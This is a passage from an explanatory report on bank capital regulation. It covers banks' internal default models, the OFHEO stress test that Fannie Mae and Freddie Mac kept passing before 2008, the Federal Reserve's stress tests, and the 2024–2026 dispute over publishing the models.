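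Even so, "manipulation" may be too simple a word. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank did not significantly change its estimate. But in 2010 the gap between estimates and actual defaults was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. A loan officer with hard-to-document doubts about a borrower has less reason to record them once recording them raises the bank's capital requirement. Many small decisions of this kind could lower the estimates without anyone altering a number.

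Large banks gained most because smaller ones could not afford the new system. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that kept the fixed weights. The increase was greatest for companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, but these were also the companies whose risk the banks underestimated most.

*Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, checks banks' models against later defaults. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, estimates were inaccurate for between 3% and 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized companies, depending on the statistical test, and this share had declined over time. Correcting the errors would lower the banking system's main capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points. These figures are not directly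 comparable with the 76% for Germany, which came from a different period and was based on the whole gap between predicted and actual defaults. But they suggest that the problem has shrunk, which the summary attributes to better data and more cautious models.

### Lawful arrangements and warning signs in public accounts

Most banks that used conduits were following the rules. In 2003 the rating agency Moody's openly described how conduits let a bank finance customers without extra capital, and American regulators granted the 2004 exemption after a long public debate. The banks did not need to deceive anyone, and regulators who disliked the result could have done what Spain and Portugal did. Much of the blame for conduits belongs to the people who wrote the rules.

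Lehman has a weaker defence. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard, and Institutional Investor's *Anton Valukas* quotes him as saying that the transactions may not have been improper in themselves. He objected to Lehman hiding them. He found enough evidence to support legal claims against several executives for misleading reports and against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. Whether an arrangement is lawful helps decide who should answer for it, but does not change how exposed a bank is when it holds 80 cents of capital for $100 of loans.

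Despite these cases, a bank's published accounts can still be a useful guide to its risk. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Failing banks usually had rising loan losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding for several years beforehand. In the data since 1959, simple models based on public accounts gave a bank that was about to fail a higher risk score than a surviving bank at least 90% of the time.

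The result has two limits. The sample covers commercial banks, so it excludes Lehman, which was an investment bank, and a method that works for thousands of ordinary banks may still miss the few very large ones whose failure would do the most damage. The models also combine several signs of weakness, whereas a bank trying to meet a capital requirement can concentrate on a single ratio. If supervisors based requirements on the models' scores, Goodhart's law suggests that the scores might predict failure less well.

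## The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

After 2008, stress tests became a central tool of American bank supervision, partly because capital ratios had failed to reflect so much risk. Congress had already ordered a stress test in 1992 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market, and from 2002 the results helped to determine how much capital they needed. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government put them into conservatorship, taking control to keep them operating, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Supervisors already had an adverse scenario before the crisis, so the later reform must have involved more than adding one.

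### Two companies and a weak supervisor

Instead of lending to home buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. They keep some and pool the rest into securities, guaranteeing investors that payments will arrive even if borrowers default. For the guarantee they charge a fee, which in this period averaged about 0.2% of the loan balance a year. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages.

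Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but private shareholders owned them. *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explains that investors expected the government to rescue the companies, although no law required it. This expectation let the companies borrow more cheaply than similar private companies.

The 1992 law created a supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and two capital requirements. The minimum requirement was 2.5% of a company's assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed for other investors. The risk-based requirement came from a stress test that OFHEO took almost a decade to design. When the test came into force, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues concluded, in a series published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting its standard had an "effectively zero" risk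 of insolvency.

### From house prices to required capital

Each quarter, OFHEO simulated what ten bad years would do to a company's existing business, using the calculation described in its final rule, *Risk-Based Capital* (2001).

The law prescribed two paths for interest rates. Over the first year, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds moved in equal monthly steps to 75% above its recent average or 50% below it, with the change generally capped at six percentage points. The yield then stayed at that level for nine years. In March 2008, for instance, it would have risen to 7.38% on one path and fallen to 2.11% on the other. The capital requirement was based on whichever path needed more capital.

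The law required OFHEO to base the test's mortgage losses on the worst regional experience on record, covering at least two years and 5% of the population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Within ten years 14.9% of them had defaulted, at an average loss of 63.3% of the balance, so lenders lost about 9.4% of what they had lent. The test assumed that house prices everywhere would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993.

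Statistical equations then turned prices and interest rates into defaults. In each period a borrower could default, prepay (pay off the loan early) or carry on. The chance of default was

P(default) = exp(X·β_D) / [1 + exp(X·β_D) + exp(X·β_P)]

Here X is a list of facts about the loan and the economy, and β_D and β_P are the weights on those facts for default and for prepayment. The chance of prepayment is the same fraction with exp(X·β_P) in the numerator. The facts included the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, whether the owner was an investor, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth.

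The weight was 0.233 for loans above 90% of the house's value and −1.150 for loans of 60% or less. The difference is 1.383, and exp(1.383) is about 4, so loans above 90% had about four times the odds of defaulting rather than continuing. By the same arithmetic, the odds were about 11 times as high in the highest band for the probability of owing more than the house was worth as in the lowest. The predicted defaults therefore depended heavily on the assumed path of house prices.

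OFHEO estimated the weights from a 10% sample of loans that the two companies had bought. The loans dated from 1979 to 1997, and the records ran to 1999. OFHEO then adjusted the weights to bring the results closer to the losses in the four states.

Finally, OFHEO added up the company's income and losses to find the least capital it could start with without running out. Suppose a company starts with $10 billion and has $1 billion left, in present value, at its lowest point. It needed $9 billion, and OFHEO added 30% for management and operational failures, making the requirement $11.7 billion.

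The law also required enough detail for other people to run the test. OFHEO printed every equation and weight in the government's official journal, promised the computer code to anyone who asked, and later offered a simulation program on its website. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements.

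### Capital to spare in June 2008

At the end of 2003, Freddie Mac needed slightly more than $5 billion in capital under the test and had more than $33 billion, according to Inman's *Fannie Freddie adequately capitalized* (2004). The surpluses were still large when house prices were falling. The figures below come from releases by OFHEO (2008) and its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA).

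| Date | Fannie Mae: required | Fannie Mae: actual | Freddie Mac: required | Freddie Mac: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | $24.7 billion | $48.7 billion | $14.1 billion | $40.9 billion |
| March 2008 | $23.1 billion | $47.7 billion | $26.1 billion | $42.2 billion |
| June 2008 | $36.3 billion | $55.6 billion | $20.1 billion | $42.9 billion |

Freddie Mac's capital requirement fell by almost a quarter in the last three months before the government began preparing these final figures. In the scenario with rising interest rates, it needed $0.24 billion in capital to survive ten years of stress.

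Some of the earlier surpluses were not real. FHFA's *Risk Based Capital* (2023) lists a surplus of $13.4 billion for Fannie Mae in June 2003, but OFHEO later forced the company to correct its accounts. The corrected figures put its 2003 capital almost exactly at the risk-based requirement and below the minimum capital requirement. OFHEO did not make the company resubmit the old test results.

OFHEO amended the rule twice in 2002 and again in 2003 and 2006. It described the 2006 changes, such as additional interest-rate indices and treatments for new activities, as technical. In 2001 it had expected that new data would "doubtlessly" lead it to re-estimate the equations from time to time, but it never re-estimated them or changed the house-price path.

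The regulator did change the minimum capital requirement. It had raised the requirement by 30% for each company after their accounting problems, and in March 2008 it cut that surcharge to 20%, partly in return for promises to raise capital. Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion, but Freddie Mac never raised the $5.5 billion it had announced.

When the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, FHFA acknowledged that both had met every capital requirement on 30 June. It still used its discretion to classify them as undercapitalised, citing growing credit problems and their inability to raise money on normal terms.

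### Equations fitted to an earlier market

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business and caused most of their losses. They used commercial records of individual loans, because OFHEO's own data were not available to them, and left out OFHEO's final adjustment to the weights.

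They first tested the equations separately from the scenario by feeding in the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. If the scenario had been the only problem, the forecasts should have been about right, but they were far too low. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, while the original equations put it at around 0.5% in both years.

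Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This roughly halved the errors after 2006. The weights for borrowers with little equity changed most. By the end of 2008, a loan above 90% of the house's value was about 16 times as likely to default as one of 60% or less, compared with four times in the old data.

A third version added credit scores, the lender's documentation of the borrower's income, local unemployment and county house prices. It predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but from 2008 its forecasts for the next quarter were too high.

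The researchers ran each version of the equations through OFHEO's ten-year scenario and compared the losses with the legal minimum capital of 0.45%. Until the beginning of 2008, the original equations showed no net loss, because expected fees exceeded expected losses even under stress. By the time of the takeover, the original equations gave a loss of 0.51% of the loan balance, the re-estimated ones 1.70%, and the version with extra variables about 3.70%. If these mortgages made up three quarters of $5.2 trillion, those losses correspond to about $20 billion, $66 billion and $144 billion.

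### A downturn that began with rising prices

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell 11% from peak to trough, while actual national prices fell almost 18% after 2006. The scenario's timing was also mild, because prices rose 2% over the first two and a half years before falling. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the newest loans went through much of their riskiest period while prices were rising.

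Frame and colleagues replaced this path with the actual path of prices. The table shows when estimated losses would first have exceeded the 0.45% minimum.

| Equations | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

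Either re-estimation or the harsher prices alone would have brought the warning forward by three quarters. With both changes and the extra variables, it would have come almost two years before the takeover.

The two faults look equal on this measure, but OFHEO could have corrected the equations much more easily than the price path. Re-estimating the equations required only data that existed at the time. Using the harsher price path required foreseeing a national fall in prices that had no precedent in the available indices and that rating agencies had also missed. Frame and colleagues do not treat the size of the fall in OFHEO's scenario as a flaw, because the costs of a test severe enough to rule out every failure could exceed its benefits. They do criticise the scenario's initial rise in prices, which OFHEO could have questioned without foresight.

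### Whether the companies adapted to the test

A published test lets a company take risks that the test measures badly. Some people who commented on OFHEO's draft rule predicted that a company could do this cheaply with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on interest rates. It could buy ones that paid out on the two prescribed interest-rate paths but were useless on slightly different ones. OFHEO replied that if it added more paths, a company could buy derivatives for those too. It planned to run other scenarios on its own, and it reserved the right to ignore new transactions that lowered the capital requirement by more than their economic benefit justified.

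Hedging did help to halve Freddie Mac's requirement on the path with rising rates in early 2008, from $10.3 billion to $5.1 billion. But the path with falling rates set the company's overall requirement, and the requirement on that path rose by 85%, mainly because of credit losses. A hedge can also reduce real risk, so a lower requirement doesn't show that the hedges were a trick.

The evidence on mortgages also points away from adaptation as the main cause. The original equations ignored credit scores and documentation, so a company exploiting them could have bought many more loans to borrowers with poor credit or unverified incomes. In these data, standards slipped only modestly. The 10th-percentile credit score among new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Loans with reduced documentation were about 10% of the total in early 2005 and grew modestly after that. When Frame and colleagues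 added these two variables, the forecasts barely changed. Local unemployment and county house prices, which the companies did not control, accounted for most of the difference in the forecasts.

The companies also had little to gain from lowering a requirement they already exceeded easily. For most of the period, the minimum requirement was stricter than the stress test's. The companies may still have adapted to the test in parts of the business that the researchers did not study, and the records on documentation are patchy. Frame and colleagues say the published test would have allowed the companies to take risks it captured badly, but they do not show that this caused the failure.

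The evidence therefore supports both explanations, outdated equations and a mild scenario, but it is stronger for the equations. Banks that used conduits had rearranged their business in response to a rule, whereas a pass for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could stop indicating low risk even if the companies did nothing, because borrowers and the housing market changed while the equations stayed the same.

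Publication may have done more harm by discouraging updates. OFHEO had to publish a new proposal and invite comments before making any important change. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, cites the case in arguing against publishing the Fed's own models. But OFHEO amended the rule four times, so the procedure cannot be the whole explanation. The companies also had political influence. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in its 2005 budget withheld money until its director was replaced. Frame and colleagues infer that OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies.

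### The loans that did not exist yet

Even the best version of the test, which used new equations and the actual fall in house prices, showed the companies as safe for most of the period before late 2006. Taken literally, this result has the implausible implication that they could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing because the test covered only mortgages already on their books and purchases they had already agreed to make. A test in 2005 left out the other loans they would buy in 2006 and 2007, yet loans from those two years made up more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008. Even in ordinary times, the test left out a large share of their business. GAO found that in each year from 1991 to 2000, the companies bought mortgages equal to 17% to 51% of their portfolio at the end of the previous year.

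Starting in 2005, the law allowed OFHEO to include new business in the stress test. GAO had advised against this because OFHEO would have to guess which loans the companies would buy in a crisis, how they would pay for them and how the housing department would respond. Those guesses could have dominated the result. The companies left new business out of their own long-term capital models for similar reasons. GAO recommended instead that examiners watch for risky new lending.

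Leaving out new loans also made the warning late and sudden. In the corrected versions, required capital stays low for years and then climbs steeply as house prices start to fall. To enforce the higher requirement, OFHEO would have had to make the companies raise large sums quickly, charge more for guarantees or buy fewer mortgages, just as home buyers were finding it harder to borrow. Frame and colleagues warn that this could have made the crisis worse.

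## American bank stress tests and the dispute over publishing them

Eight months after the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, American supervisors led by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, published the results of a different kind of stress test. Its scenario addressed the crisis then under way, supervisors themselves examined the banks' figures, and weak banks had to raise money. The test became an annual exercise, and in 2020 the Fed began using the results to calculate how much capital each large bank needed. This gave banks more reason to find out how the test worked and a stronger legal argument for making the Fed tell them. In September 2026 the Fed adopted much of what the banks had asked for.

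### Nineteen firms in the spring of 2009

By late 2008 investors had lost confidence in large American banks. Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, recalls that many banks could not credibly say how much they might lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. The government had already invested tens of billions of dollars in banks that passed a conventional check of their current condition. Investors were still nervous, according to *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021).

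The new test covered the 19 banks and other financial firms that officials considered most important to the system. It assumed a longer and deeper recession than forecasters expected, including another severe fall in house prices. Regulators built models to estimate a range of loss rates for each type of loan in this scenario, then worked with each bank to review its holdings. Supervisors checked the banks' data and modelling assumptions, which made the loss estimates easier to believe. They also judged how well each bank planned its capital.

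Suppose a bank has $60 billion of capital and regulators require it to hold at least $40 billion. In the scenario, it would lose 8% of its $200 billion of mortgages, or $16 billion, and 18% of its $100 billion of credit card loans, or $18 billion. If it earned $10 billion over the same period, its capital would fall to $36 billion, so it would have to raise $4 billion.

Ten of the 19 firms had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months, and nine of them found private investors in time. The authorities published the scenario, the basic method and each firm's result. After the results came out in May 2009, bank shares recovered and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis, though lending took longer to recover.

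Public money helped make this success possible. Congress had set aside funds that the Treasury could invest in banks, and another federal agency was guaranteeing banks' borrowing. Supervisors could therefore publish bad news about a bank with less fear of causing its collapse. Barr adds that because taxpayers' money was at risk, the test had to be rigorous and open.

### From a yearly exam to a formula

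The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis, required regular stress tests of large banks. The Fed projects most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. The severe scenario resembles a deep post-war recession and gets harsher when the economy is doing well. *Stress Testing* (2024), a note from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, cites the rule that unemployment in the scenario must rise by at least three to five percentage points and reach at least 10%. The scenario must therefore add six points if unemployment is 4%, but three to five are enough if it is already 8%. The rule is meant to offset borrowers' tendency to look safest in a boom.

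From 2011 the Fed also reviewed how each bank planned its capital. It could stop a bank from paying dividends or buying back shares if the bank ended the scenario with too little capital, or if its planning was poor. On the second ground, known as the qualitative objection, a bank could fail the review even if it had enough capital in the scenario.

Banks also had to make their own projections. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a comment article on Risk.net ("DFAST" stands for the Dodd-Frank Act stress test), reports how Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, explained this in 2011. He compared a supervisor who gives banks detailed instructions to a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never learns whether the child can solve one alone.

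Large banks complained that the test was separate from their ordinary capital requirements, that the qualitative assessment was subjective, and that they could not predict the results and so held extra capital. In 2020 the Fed responded with the stress capital buffer, which each bank must hold on top of the minimum:

Buffer = fall in the capital ratio under stress + one year of planned dividends

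The fall is the bank's starting ratio minus its lowest ratio in the scenario. Both terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%.

For example, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets might have a capital ratio that falls 3.2 points in the scenario, from 12% to 8.8%. If it plans to pay $3 billion in dividends, or 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is the sum of the two, 3.8%, or $19 billion. A safer bank with the same dividends whose ratio fell by only one point would get 1.6% from the formula but have to hold the minimum of 2.5%. The Bank Policy Institute says only about a dozen banks have a buffer above this minimum, so a somewhat better or worse result would not change the buffer for the others.

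The Fed dropped the qualitative objection when it introduced the buffer. Examiners still assess capital planning, but as part of ordinary supervision. Barr now thinks the change may have made the test less valuable, because the Fed considers fewer facts about a bank when judging whether it has enough capital. The change also removed a ground for failure that a bank could not address by adjusting its portfolio.

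Large banks' common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, has grown from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) puts the increase at more than $1 trillion since 2009. This capital can absorb losses from any cause, including those no scenario covered. But regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements after the crisis, so the increase isn't due to the tests alone.

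### Hedges that paid out in the scenario

The critics who expected derivatives to defeat OFHEO's test had a point, because something similar happened in the Fed's tests. According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s began buying "macro hedges", many of which would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. These short-term hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. They reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks.

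Barr objects that a bank could not have kept this protection when it needed it. As a real downturn approached, sellers would have raised their prices, making the hedges prohibitively expensive to renew. The test gave the bank credit for insurance that would probably have lapsed partway through the recession.

The stress capital buffer did not exist in the late 2010s, but the same trick would lower a bank's capital requirement under the 2020 formula. Suppose the bank in the example buys hedges that pay $4 billion in the scenario. The fall in its capital shrinks from $16 billion to $12 billion, or from 3.2% of risk-weighted assets to 2.4%, and its required buffer drops from $19 billion to $15 billion. If the bank pays the freed $4 billion to shareholders and the recession comes after the hedges expire, it faces the original losses with $4 billion less capital to absorb them.

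Barr names no banks and gives no exact amounts. He uses the episode to argue against publishing the models, but it only partly supports that argument. The banks bought these hedges while the Fed withheld the full models, because they could already predict the kind of scenario it would choose. Supervisors also eventually dealt with the hedges. The case does show that a bank with only partial knowledge of a test can find a cheap way to improve its result.

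### Results that banks could predict

Researchers at the Treasury's Office of Financial Research studied how predictable the results had become. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* describes their 2017 working paper, which used tests from 2015 to 2017, when the Fed ran both an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Across the banks, the researchers found a "nearly perfect linear relationship" between loan-loss rates in the two scenarios, so anyone who knew a bank's loss rate in the milder one could calculate its rate in the harsher one almost exactly.

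This is partly unsurprising, since mild and severe recessions tend to hurt the same borrowers. But the pattern means that supervisors learned very little about lending from the additional scenario. A scenario with a different kind of shock might have ranked the banks differently. The pattern does not show that banks were gaming the test, though the researchers warned that predictable results could encourage them to prepare for the test and neglect unusual or hard-to-detect risks.

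Nobody can repeat the analysis on newer data, because since 2020 the Fed has published results only for the severely adverse scenario. Most banks now take part in the tests every other year, and many no longer have to run their own. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* argues that these changes make it harder for outsiders to notice if banks are copying the Fed's models. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned of a "model monoculture" in which banks would copy the Fed's models and stop developing ones suited to their own risks. The banks' models would then miss any risk that the Fed's model missed.

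After becoming the Fed's head of supervision in 2022, Barr added scenarios that did not affect banks' capital requirements, so the Fed could choose them for what it might learn. One combined a weak economy with high inflation, and another assumed that large financial firms outside the banking system failed.

### How much an examiner should reveal

Economists have studied when an examiner should keep its methods secret. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams describe how revealing the regulator's models leads banks to game the tests, while secrecy can make a bank avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) analyses a similar problem with an auditor and a company manager, and lists bank stress tests among its applications.

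In Matsuno's example, the auditor has worked out the right value, X, for an asset. The manager knows only that X lies between 1 and 9, with every value equally likely, and wants to report the highest value the auditor will accept. The auditor's loss is (r − X)² if she accepts a report r and 1 if she rejects it, so she accepts any report within 1 of X. Before the manager reports, she can tell him something about X, but she can't lie.

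If she tells him X exactly, he reports X + 1, the highest value she will accept. Her loss is always 1, the same as if she had rejected the report.

If she says nothing, every report from 2 to 8 has the same one-in-four chance of being close enough, so he reports 8. She rejects it whenever X is below 7, which happens three quarters of the time. Her average loss when she accepts is 1/3, so her expected loss is

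¾ × 1 + ¼ × ⅓ ≈ 0.83

She can do better with a vague but truthful hint, such as telling him only whether X is between 1 and 2, 2 and 5, or 5 and 9. He then reports 2, 4 or 8, and her expected loss falls to 0.58. The hint gives him a reason to report less when X is low, without telling him exactly how far he can go. Matsuno proves that ranges of equal length are best, and with five of them she accepts every report and her expected loss is about 0.25.

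| What the auditor reveals | What the manager reports | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value | X + 1 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 8 | 0.83 |
| One of three unequal ranges | 2, 4 or 8 | 0.58 |
| One of five equal ranges | 1 above the bottom of the range | 0.25 |

Before the recent reforms, the Fed gave banks something a little like the auditor's hint. It described its models in general terms each year, and it explained major changes and phased them in over two years, but it did not release everything a bank would need to reproduce the results.

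The example is a weak argument against full disclosure, though, because its assumptions guarantee that full disclosure comes out worst. The manager cares only about inflating the number, so once he knows X he always takes everything the auditor will tolerate. The auditor also knows the right value, whereas the banks' main complaint is that the Fed's models are wrong, and being vague about them would not fix them. The manager also cannot change the asset. Matsuno notes that a manager who could choose the transaction might pick one that is easy to game, and a bank choosing its loans is closer to that position. The example does show that an examiner need not choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

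### The banks' case for publication

In December 2024, trade associations for the banks sued the Fed over the secrecy of parts of the test. They argued that the Fed should publish its proposed models and scenarios for comment before using them. The Fed announced the same month that it would seek comment on both. Barr says it did so in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it.

The 2020 buffer had strengthened the banks' legal position. Once a test result determines how much capital a bank must hold, the model behind it looks much more like a regulation, which American agencies normally have to publish in draft. In a note written before the lawsuit, the Bank Policy Institute argues that anyone the government restricts has a legal right to know the rules. It compares the Fed's approach to a speed limit set by a secret algorithm, with drivers crawling along and getting fined at random.

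The note replies to Daniel Tarullo, the former Fed governor who guided the tests from 2009 to 2017. He had warned that a bank with the full model could concentrate its assets just on the favourable side of a cutoff in the model. For example, if the model treated everyone above a certain credit score alike, the bank could lend only to people slightly above that score, and so hold less capital without taking much less risk.

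The Bank Policy Institute calls this concern misplaced or greatly overstated. It says that banks plan for the medium to long term, so they have limited reason to reshape their lending to suit a model, and that the Fed has shown it can prevent uneconomic decisions. It also points out that ordinary capital rules are completely public, as are the market shocks that banks with large trading businesses apply to their own holdings. It argues that regulators should have kept these secret too if publication were so dangerous.

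The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the history of public capital rules does not suggest that gaming is trivial. Banks sponsored hundreds of billions of dollars of commercial paper through conduits under a public rule. The market-shock example also leaves out timing, because a bank can exploit a published scenario only while it can still change the holdings the test will cover.

The argument about accuracy is stronger. A secret model can be wrong for years without outsiders finding the error. The Bank Policy Institute says the Fed's models predict lower trading revenue when markets are volatile, although that revenue has usually risen at such times. It also says the models overstated some costs after banks' balance sheets grew suddenly in the pandemic. A comment process is good at collecting specific criticisms like these.

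Its other evidence is less convincing. Banks' own models usually project much smaller losses than the Fed's in the same scenario, which it takes as a sign that the Fed's models are poor. But a bank's lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, since German banks' own estimates of default risk were too low where those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold.

Unpredictable results also lead banks to hold spare capital in case next year's requirement rises, and they have only one quarter to adjust if it does. The Bank Policy Institute says this makes loans and other products more expensive. Feldberg and Metrick suspect that many complaints about models and scenarios are really about how fast banks have to act on the results. They think both sides have a point, because raising capital quickly is expensive for a bank, but the public benefits when banks adjust faster.

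Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, had made a similar case as a governor. In a speech reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman shares outline for improving bank stress tests* (2024), she said the tests had many virtues but varied too much from year to year and could be fairer, more transparent and more useful. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), she presented the reforms as keeping the Fed's promise to seek comment. When the Fed postponed new buffers in February 2026, she said that waiting would give it a chance to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", according to a release reposted by Mondo Visione (2026).

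### Barr's warning and alternative

Barr compares full disclosure to giving students the exam questions in advance. A real crisis comes without warning, so the test should measure how a bank copes with conditions it has not fully anticipated. If a bank knew which assets were riskier than the models estimated, it could buy more of them, and many banks might buy the same ones.

The comment process could also weaken the test even if no bank games it. Banks have an incentive to point out where a model overstates their losses and to keep quiet where it understates them. If the Fed corrects the errors it hears about, required capital will tend to fall with each round of comments, even if every correction is justified. The Fed could offset this by looking for understated losses itself, but each important change would also have to go through the comment process. Barr fears that the models would go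 out of date, as OFHEO's did.

Barr got an early example in February 2026, when the Fed decided to keep buffers at their existing levels until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called the existing levels "outdated" and voted against keeping them. Bowman's answer was reasonable, since it would be odd to set requirements with models that the Fed was about to correct. But the Fed had decided in advance not to act on the up-to-date information that the 2026 test would produce about each bank's risks.

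In a statement on the October 2025 proposals, published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr also predicted that banks would hold less capital above their requirements once the test became routine. The industry largely agrees about what banks would do, but it considers some of this "spare" capital wasteful, while Barr regards it as protection in a crisis.

Barr would instead stop using the tests to set capital requirements. The Fed would set the buffers by ordinary regulation, probably at 2.5% for most banks and higher for the largest ones with big trading businesses. It could then run several scenarios a year, change its models whenever it liked and keep publishing each bank's results. Barr argues that the Fed would have no legal reason to put the models out for comment, since the results would no longer determine a legal requirement.

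A fixed buffer would remove much of the reward for gaming the test, though not all of it, because investors would still read the results. Barr concedes that it would reflect each bank's particular risks less well, and proposes that the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. It would also still depend on risk weights, which banks have also arbitraged in the past. The industry rejected the plan. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, quoted in Banking Dive, called it "poor policy" and said it would abandon the Fed's move towards transparency.

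### The rules of September 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports, and Barr cast the only vote against. Bao Yilong, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main changes:

- Each year the Fed will invite public comment on the scenarios and on any major change to the models.
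- A bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two annual results. Averaging starts in 2028, so that both results come from models that have been open to comment.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
- The Fed is updating its framework for designing scenarios and changing the test calendar.

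The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, although Bowman said public comments had led to two new provisions (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). In 2025 the Fed had asked whether it should do something similar to OFHEO, which had written its equations into the regulation itself, but it did not go that far.

The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly variation in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years' results should have about that effect. If a bank's last three results are A, B and C, the average moves from (A + B)/2 to (B + C)/2, a change of (C − A)/2. Without averaging, the change would be C − B. When results vary randomly around a stable level, the gap between A and C is typically as large as the gap between B and C, so averaging halves the change.

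But averaging treats a real increase in risk the same way as random variation. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected loss rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, the average is 4% in the first year and reaches 5% only in the second. For a year the bank holds one percentage point less capital than the latest test result would require.

The second set of market shocks makes the test harder to game, because a hedge that covers only one set no longer improves the result. A bank that knew both sets in time could still hedge against both, so the size of the effect depends on when banks see the shocks.

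Bowman said the reforms would assure the public that stress losses and capital requirements properly reflect the risks banks take. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed them as more accurate and better for planning. Barr said they would significantly weaken the test and with it the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise. Like Barr, Appel wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital requirements.

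The 2026 test followed the old rules. It covered 32 banks and assumed a deep global recession with trouble in property and corporate debt, according to Retail Banker International (2026). All the large banks passed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform.

Either safer banks or an easier test would produce that result. Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones, and a Federal Reserve staff memo shows that the final version reduced some of the shocks to securities and commodities. The Fed had also proposed changes to its models for 2026. It could separate these explanations by running the 2026 balance sheets through an earlier year's scenario and models.

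Bao reports that after the results, the large banks announced dividends and share repurchases that broke the record set in 2019. The payouts fit Barr's prediction that banks would hold less spare capital, though high profits could also explain the record.

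## Banks that failed after stress scenarios had missed their weakness

After the American test of 2009 helped to restore confidence in large banks, European supervisors ran tests in 2010 and 2011. Two Irish banks passed the 2010 test, and eight months later their central bank told them to raise €18.5 billion of capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test with one of the better scores and needed a rescue within twelve weeks. Silicon Valley Bank, which people often mention alongside these cases, failed in March 2023 without ever having taken the Fed's stress test.

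### Government bonds that could not default

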